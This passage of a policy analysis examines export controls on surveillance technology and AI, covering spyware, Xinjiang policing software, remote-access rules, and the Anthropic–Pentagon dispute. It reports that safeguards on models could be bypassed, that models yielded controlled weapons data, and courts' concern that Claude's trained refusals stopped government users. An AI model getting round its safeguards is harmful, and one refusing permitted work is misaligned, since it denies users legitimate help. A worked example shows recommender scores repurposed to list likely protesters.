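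The study uses the term "single-use" technologies for the tools that Wassenaar members have added to the dual-use list since 2012, because their makers design them solely for police and intelligence agencies. The intended use of these tools is fairly clear, and the difficult decision is which agencies should have them.

Because so few countries host this industry, a small number of governments could control most of it. The study counts 43 states that have promised to use export controls against the misuse of surveillance tools, and 68% of the companies are based in them. The rest are based elsewhere, and companies can also move. FinFisher, the maker of the FinSpy spyware, reportedly shifted work to offices outside the Wassenaar countries after the controls on intrusion software were introduced. Other companies stayed, and one European producer told researchers that export controls had advantages,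 such as more support from its government.

Another gap is that spyware can move between EU member states without the licence required to export it outside the EU, although a European Parliament inquiry found that some governments had used it against critics and political opponents. Hackers for hire may avoid the controls altogether if they break into a phone themselves and send the client only the stolen messages, because no controlled software then has to cross a border.

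The Article 5 catch-all could have closed some of these gaps, but Bromley and Maletta found no reports that any authority or exporter had triggered it. The regulation also lets member states require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items on their own initiative, but only five had done so by October 2024.

Refusing a licence can be difficult too. In many countries the exporter can challenge the decision in court, where officials may have to show that the product was likely to contribute to serious abuses. The link to abuse is less direct for spyware than for a rifle, because spyware may only reveal where a victim is. Switzerland deals with this by refusing a licence if there is "reason to believe" that the final recipient will use the product for repression. In the EU, officials assessing surveillance tools also consider the criteria for arms exports. In April 2025 the EU extended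 those criteria to cover items that might "facilitate" repression as well as those that might be used to commit it.

### The US blacklist

The United States licenses surveillance exports as well, and it has also acted against companies that make spyware. In November 2021 it put NSO Group and three other companies, from Israel, Russia and Singapore, on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. In July 2023 it added four companies from the Intellexa and Cytrox groups, which are behind the Predator spyware. All four were in Europe, three of them in EU member states whose own export controls were supposed to deal with such products.

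A listing restricts what NSO Group can buy from American suppliers and may also discourage investors, but it does not stop the company from selling Pegasus to a foreign police force. Other measures went further. A presidential order in March 2023 limited US government agencies' purchases of risky commercial spyware, and in 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa.

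Bromley and Maletta report that observers widely credit the US measures with significantly affecting the companies, partly because the government used several at once. Officials could also act quickly after a scandal, without first agreeing on a technical definition of spyware with 41 other countries.

But one government can reverse such measures as easily as it imposes them. The Trump administration's record through 2025 was mixed. In May 2025 it reportedly declined to take NSO Group off the Entity List. In August the immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware maker, which the previous administration had paused for a review. In December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, and officials told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. Removing people who have left a business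 is a normal part of sanctions, since it gives others a reason to leave. Reviving the Paragon contract was a clearer change of direction, because it made the US government a customer of the industry it had been trying to restrain.

### American software in Chinese policing

Blacklists and definitions of spyware do little to control ordinary products. An Associated Press investigation concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The investigation was based on leaked emails, confidential government documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews.

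Many of the products are standard business software. The Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* describes Chinese police systems that used databases from Oracle and Microsoft and cloud software from VMware. Mapping systems built with American software alert the police when Uyghurs, Tibetans or dissidents leave a permitted area. A haulage company can use the same function to learn when a lorry leaves its route.

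The best-documented case involves i2, a program for analysing and displaying data about people. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell it to Chinese police. Kang reports that Landasoft supplied it to police in Xinjiang, the region where China later detained around a million people, most of them from the Uyghur minority. Landasoft then copied i2 to make its own product, which one of its project managers described in an email as "developed based on i2".

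Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police data into files on much of Xinjiang's population and attached labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. In February 2018, it flagged a pharmacist for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. The software was unreliable, and Landasoft's engineers once had to fix a bug urgently so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. Officers were still told that "computers cannot lie", according to a former engineer for the Xinjiang government.

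IBM replied that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. It called its past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". The leaked emails describe sales by IBM's agents, so both accounts could be true if a reseller did not tell IBM who the final customer was. The partnership ended too late to matter much, because Landasoft already knew i2 well enough to copy it.

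Other companies also defended themselves:

| Company | Reply to the Associated Press |
|---|---|
| Dell | It conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls |
| Microsoft | It found no evidence of knowing sales to the police or military for updates to China's main policing system |
| Cisco | It is committed to human rights, and lawsuits could penalise companies for legal exports of off-the-shelf products |
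| Nvidia | It does not make surveillance systems or work with police in China |
| Esri, a maker of mapping software | It denied involvement |
| Oracle | It did not comment on the record |

The Xinjiang government said that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects people's legal rights and does not target any ethnic group.

Some marketing strongly suggests that sellers knew something about how their products would be used. In 2019 Dell advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition" that it and a Chinese surveillance firm offered to police. In 2022 Seagate promoted hard drives that would help Chinese police "control key persons", an official term for people on a blacklist. Hard drives are general-purpose products, but Seagate's own marketing described a repressive use.

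The evidence is strongest for i2, where the reporters had emails and a leaked copy of Landasoft's software. For databases and storage, the evidence proves that the police used American products but not that they would have struggled without them. Engineers did tell the reporters that foreign software was irreplaceable at the time because of its performance and compatibility with existing systems. Chinese companies have since replaced some of it.

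It is unclear whether any of the sales broke the law. The United States banned exports of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products. Raj Bhala, a professor of trade law, called the issues a "gray area".

### Shop software sold to the police

A made-up example shows how the tests apply to one product. A company in the EU sells a program that uses a shop's cameras to count visitors. The program can also store faces and send an alert when a known shoplifter returns. The company sells one copy to a retailer in a city outside the EU and an identical copy to that city's police force, which has a record of detaining peaceful demonstrators.

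| Test | Retailer | City police |
|---|---|---|
| Listed features | No surveillance entry covers it | The same |
| Design purpose | Counting customers and preventing theft | The same |
| Public availability | No exemption, because the program is not public | The same |
| End user | No red flags | Obvious red flags |
| EU definition | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The program has the same status under the control list for both buyers because it does not intercept communications or break into devices. Its encryption might fall under a separate entry, but that entry would apply to both copies. Publishing the source code would not separate the two buyers either, since the exemptions for published software do not depend on the buyer.

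The two sales differ only under the end-user test, and that difference matters under the EU catch-all only if the program is a cyber-surveillance item. The program probably isn't one, because its main purpose was to help shops. Article 5 would therefore probably not require the company to notify anyone, even if the police chief told the salesperson that the force wanted to identify demonstrators. An official who preferred the "objectively enable" reading could argue that face matching is enough to make the program a cyber-surveillance item, and the European Commission notes that it and the member states decide such cases one by one in an expert group.

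The condition that surveillance be covert may even cover the less dangerous use and exempt the more dangerous one. If the retailer puts up a sign about counting visitors but also matches their faces, its surveillance can count as covert because customers do not know about the matching. If the police put up large signs announcing facial recognition in the main square, their surveillance is open, although the demonstrators are in more danger than the shoppers. The signs may also frighten people away from the protest.

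The result could change if the police ordered a special version that secretly searched recordings from every camera in the city for a list of faces. Its main purpose would be covert surveillance, and the company would have to notify its authority if it knew about the intended repression. But if the police bought the standard program and hired a local programmer to add the search, the company would have exported only shop software.

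A member state could still stop the sale to the police, since the regulation allows national controls on unlisted items for human rights reasons. But officials would need to learn of the sale in time, and a competitor in another member state might be free to make the same sale.

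## When software is used remotely and never handed over

The company that makes the shop software could also keep the program on its own servers. The police would upload their video, and the company's computers would compare the faces and send back a list of matches. The police would learn as much as they could from their own copy of the program, even though no copy had left the company. Companies offer most of the strongest AI models this way, and export law handles it badly because it regulates transfers.

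### What a remote user receives

US dual-use controls apply to goods, software and technology. When someone uses a program remotely, the program and the server it runs on stay in the data centre. The user sends a request and receives a result, which is normally neither software nor the know-how behind it. The supplier has provided a service, and the export regulations contain few rules about services.

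BIS took this view in a series of advisory opinions, which answer questions about how the regulations apply. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud service, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Offering the same software for download abroad is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also mentions a 2011 opinion and notes that companies have widely relied on all three, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

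In the Cadence case, staff of the Chinese military university downloaded the company's design programs. If Cadence had instead run the programs on servers in California and let the university's engineers log in, it might not have exported any software. The university was on the Entity List, but a listing restricts exports of items, and the engineers would have received only their own finished designs.

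Remote use can reasonably be treated differently from handing over a copy, because a supplier that keeps the program can close the user's account and record what the user did. But a customer who only wants the results loses little by not having the program. For example, a foreign intelligence service looking for weak points in a power company's network needs a list of them, and it makes little difference whose computer produced it.

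Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending on 30 June 2026. It would change the main export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access to items covered by the regulations. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs new powers to control remote access. That is plausible, but legislators also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have, so BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence.

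### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as if it already had the power, when Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use restricted cybersecurity abilities.

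Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, and it disabled both models for all users worldwide. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee under US protection. A French engineer on a work visa in Chicago is therefore a foreign person, despite having an American internet address. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to check the immigration status of its users, including those who reach its models through other companies' products.

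In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, the government withdrew the requirement.

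The first letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the military intelligence rule, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries.

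Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting an item. Technology has to be required for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify what the models were required for. The department had also never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, although the legal definition of technology has contained the word "models" since at least 1996.

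The department also had to treat access to the models as a "release" of technology, which contradicted its earlier opinions. A release normally means that a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, but a chatbot user sees neither the model's weights nor its code.

Another objection was that the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter applied it to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, although it accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Any control on remote access by nationality has a real weakness, because a Russian agency can open an account through a front company in Canada. The government could have argued that this justified covering every foreigner. But the same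 argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything sold online, and the government chose to limit the rule to certain countries.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The directive's withdrawal settled none of the legal questions, and courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force unless the government seems likely to repeat it.

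The reach of the precedent depends on what the department thought it was controlling. If access to any capable model is an export, every American company that sells AI services to foreigners or employs foreign engineers may need licences. On a narrower reading, officials wanted only to keep unusually strong hacking abilities away from foreign agencies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical criteria in its temporary control category, which it used in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. Developers would then know in advance which models worried the government.

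### Whether a model's answers can be exports

A language model's answer could be an export even if access to the model is not. The advisory opinions never covered users who receive controlled technology, and a language model can produce technical explanations. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly applies to such answers. The State Department's weapons rules cover "technical data" needed to design, produce or operate a defence article, and the dual-use rules cover technology in a similar way. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the information.

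The Law Reform Institute tested whether current models produce information of this kind. It worked with an expert who had classified weapons technology for the State Department, and asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapons. The test was only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were correct, and the institute did not measure how often such answers occur.

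Just Security concludes that if a model's answer is an export, the exporter must be the company that developed the model and gave the foreign user access, because the user is the recipient. Companies can face civil penalties for export violations they neither knew about nor intended, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

Public information is exempt, and a published fact stays exempt when a model repeats it. The exemption therefore often applies to models that learn from public information, but Just Security gives several reasons why it will not cover everything. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The exemption in the weapons rules is also narrower than the one for dual-use items, so a page on a public website might qualify under the dual-use rules but not the weapons rules. A private answer to one user is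 also not itself a publication.

Combinations of public facts are the hardest case. The "required" test for dual-use technology helps a little because it would exclude a general explanation of the Kalman filter. But it might cover advice on reaching a controlled level of accuracy with a particular guidance system, even if every sentence comes from a public source.

Export specialists can take hours to classify one piece of technical information. Suppose a model gives a billion answers a day and one in 100,000 is technical enough to need a specialist. At three hours per review, each day's 10,000 reviews would occupy 3,750 people working eight-hour days. The specialists would also need to know each user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A developer could instead block whole subjects, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing that students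 and ordinary engineers would lose a useful tool.

Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive subjects, accept that no filter is perfect and consider what foreign models can already do. Stopping an American model from answering a question achieves little if a Chinese model gives the same answer. The problem is more manageable inside AI companies, where foreign employees may use stronger models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The company knows who these employees are and can record what they ask, as universities and arms makers already do when foreign staff work near controlled technology.

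### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Remote access matters for hardware too, because a company can rent chips it is not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that advanced chips have needed a licence since November 2023 if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. A Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them out. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes such an arrangement, in which ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was to use about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a local cloud operator, Aolani.

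A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August a US agency was working out how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

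A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a specialist who said they had never seen this happen before.

An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power. The same rule covers access by companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application on its merits.

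The rule also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator may need a licence at that point, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule applies even to foreign-made products in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value, according to Morrison Foerster. Such products are normally exempt from US export rules.

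The rule still depends on the export of a physical chip, or on a change in the use of one that is already abroad. BIS has not declared that using a computer remotely is an export. This approach is probably safer in court than the June letters, because nobody disputes that a chip is an item. But the rule does not seem to stop an American data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company, because its summary refers to overseas data centres and a chip that never leaves the United States has not been exported. The rule also does not restrict remote use of ordinary software, such as the face-matching service at the start of this section, when that software runs on less powerful hardware.

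Enforcement will depend on what data centres learn about their customers. The rule expects them to investigate direct and indirect ownership. But a customer can hide its owner behind a front company, and a supplier's sales staff may help disguise a customer, as some at Cadence did. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement could double the US lead over China in available computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve. That scenario also includes an end to chip smuggling and to licences for one of Nvidia's chips, so the remote-access rule would account for only part of the difference. By 2030 the lead would range from five to seventeen times,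 depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself.

### What counts as significant computing power

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). US rules work out a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

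TPP of one H100 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

chips needed to reach the threshold = 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be more than 100 times over the threshold.

A customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over linked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts sites together if they share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A customer could still rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would matter much less for a task that divides easily, such as searching separate batches of photographs.

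The threshold fits BIS's stated purpose for the rule, which is to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models. If each of 760 chips sustains 400 trillion operations per second, together they can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. That is about 2% of the limit in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, too little to train a leading model.

The 760 chips provide plenty of computing power for surveillance. They could train the vehicle detector described earlier, which takes about 10¹⁹ operations, in about half a minute. A language model with 10 billion weights needs about 10¹² operations to read a 50-token message. Even at a tenth of their usual speed, the chips could process 30,000 such messages per second, or about 2.6 billion a day. That is nearly two a day for every person in China, and the cluster would need no licence under this rule.

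### Recommender systems and the profiling of people

Above the threshold, the rule exempts one kind of software by its purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as "those used by online retailers or social media companies", on the grounds that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is valuable to a company like ByteDance, whose main product is an app that chooses videos for its users.

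Recommender systems filter and rank a large number of options using information about users and about what is on offer, as Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, explain. One common method describes each person and each video with a list of numbers and multiplies them to predict interest. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for politics and one for cooking:

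score = (person's politics × video's politics) + (person's cooking × video's cooking)

A protest video has the values 0.9 and 0.1, and a cooking video has 0.1 and 0.9.

| Person (politics, cooking) | Protest video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Ben (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Chen (0.5, 0.6) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The app reads each row and shows the person the video with the higher score, so Ana gets the protest video and the other two get the cooking video. A security service could instead read the protest column to list the people most likely to be interested in protests, with Ana first and Chen second. Chen would be on the list despite never having opened a protest video. The model, the data and the scores are the same in both cases. Advertisers already read a column this way to find the people most likely to buy a product.

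Real systems learn hundreds of numbers for each person from what that person watches, skips and buys. Learning these numbers takes far more computing power than using them. Scoring a billion people against one video, with 256 numbers each, takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations, a small fraction of the arithmetic one H100 can do in a second. A company could therefore train a recommender on thousands of exempt chips in Malaysia, copy the finished numbers to China and produce the list of likely protesters there on an ordinary computer.

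The rule's summary leaves unclear whether "commercial" describes the company or what the system does. If it describes the company, the exemption could cover a social media company that ranks its users for the police. But BIS justifies the exemption on the grounds that "these functions" are harmless, and picking out dissidents is a different function from suggesting videos, so the better reading is that the exemption would not cover chips used to pick out dissidents. A data centre operator would have trouble applying this reading. It may be able to tell from the pattern of work whether a customer is training a recommender or a large language model, although some newer recommenders are designed like language models. But it can't tell from that pattern who will read the scores.

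BIS's examples of the danger also support the exemption only in part. They include better weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". A recommender does not design weapons, but it determines which of millions of posts people see, which is a large part of how disinformation spreads.

Removing the exemption would do little to protect people a government wants to watch. Online shops and video apps would need licences for much of their ordinary work outside China, while a security service could still do its profiling with a few hundred chips, or with Chinese-made ones. A control meant to prevent profiling would have to cover the personal data and the lists made from it, and the November rule covers neither.

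## Restrictions set by the companies that build the software

A company can restrict uses of its software that export rules allow. The maker of a face-matching service, for example, could ban identifying demonstrators in its contracts, decline to sell to certain police forces, or program the service to reject certain searches. These restrictions can apply at home as well as abroad, and a company can change them faster than a government can change a control list. But a company can enforce a contract only if it learns that a customer has broken it, a reputable customer may not disclose its plans, and a single request seldom shows how the result will be used.

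### The contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over such a contract is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and launches the attack by itself, or for mass surveillance of Americans, though the surveillance ban did not cover foreigners.

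In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all of the department's contracts to buy AI services.

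Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could be grave. On the surveillance ban, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how it used the software. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's worry was reasonable,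 because an officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concerns about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

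Both sides may have overestimated the two bans, which were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the Pentagon's prompts or see directly how the military used Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor, a leak or a newspaper. The bans therefore gave Anthropic less power over operations than the Pentagon feared and Americans less protection than the publicity suggested.

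### The ultimatum and the two designations

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. Lin pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

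Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

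The two laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A law that Congress passed after concerns it raised in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
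| What it applies to | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin concluded that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under Section 3252. The Pentagon's case had relied on Anthropic being able to disable or change Claude during an operation, but Lin's order describes undisputed evidence that it could not. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has no access to it. Anthropic can change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but still argued that it could not trust Anthropic.

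Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The order covered the formal designation, Trump's instruction to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon did not have to prove a bad motive, because Section 4713 covers "any person" who may manipulate a product. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The majority accepted that Anthropic might be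 unable to switch off a deployed model, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape each of them.

That reasoning about new versions is plausible, although it gives little weight to the testing that Lin described. Tests before deployment would probably reveal a model that refuses routine military work, but they might miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation, which could matter most in a battle. The majority resolved that doubt in the Secretary's favor. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

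Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. A company that openly states what its product may not be used for does neither. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The record contains evidence for both courts' findings. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, which supports the majority. In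 the memorandum that was the main justification for both designations, Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin.

The majority's broad reading is a problem for other suppliers. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is a black box in this sense, and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If these traits are enough for a designation, the Secretary can choose which developers to designate. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

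### What happened after the rulings

The surviving label bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. Lin's ruling blocked the wider bans, so contractors can use Claude for other work and civilian agencies can buy it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request in separate briefs (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary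 when Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

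### The terms that other developers accepted

Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's clause in different forms. OpenAI announced its agreement on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, published part of the wording and amended it a few days later. The terms for xAI and Google are known from press reports by Axios in February 2026 and The Information in April.

| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
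|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A list of uses, longer than for commercial customers | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for them without appropriate human oversight |
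| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but its limit on weapons depends on what existing rules require. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. But a limit taken from existing law has the same gaps as that law, which is why Anthropic wanted something stricter. Google's reported terms are weaker still, since they describe an intention and give Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

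*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud. This makes it harder to build a model into a drone that has to work without a network connection, but a model on a distant server could still choose targets and send the list to a weapon. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater", although Amodei was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a rival.

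Google's position has changed the most. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After employees protested, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, and it let the contract end in 2019. In February 2025 it replaced both promises with references to human oversight, due diligence, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

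No customer could hold Google to its pledge, so the company could drop it by editing a web page. A contract is harder to change because both parties have to agree, but customers normally want fewer restrictions, so they are unlikely to object if the supplier offers to drop one.

### What a cloud company can see

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Most of the recordings were stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

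Microsoft had already examined its work for the Israeli military that spring and found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people, but it acknowledged that it could not see what customers do with software on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it opened another review. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

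Smith said that the reviewers had not looked at the customer's data, because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbade it. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

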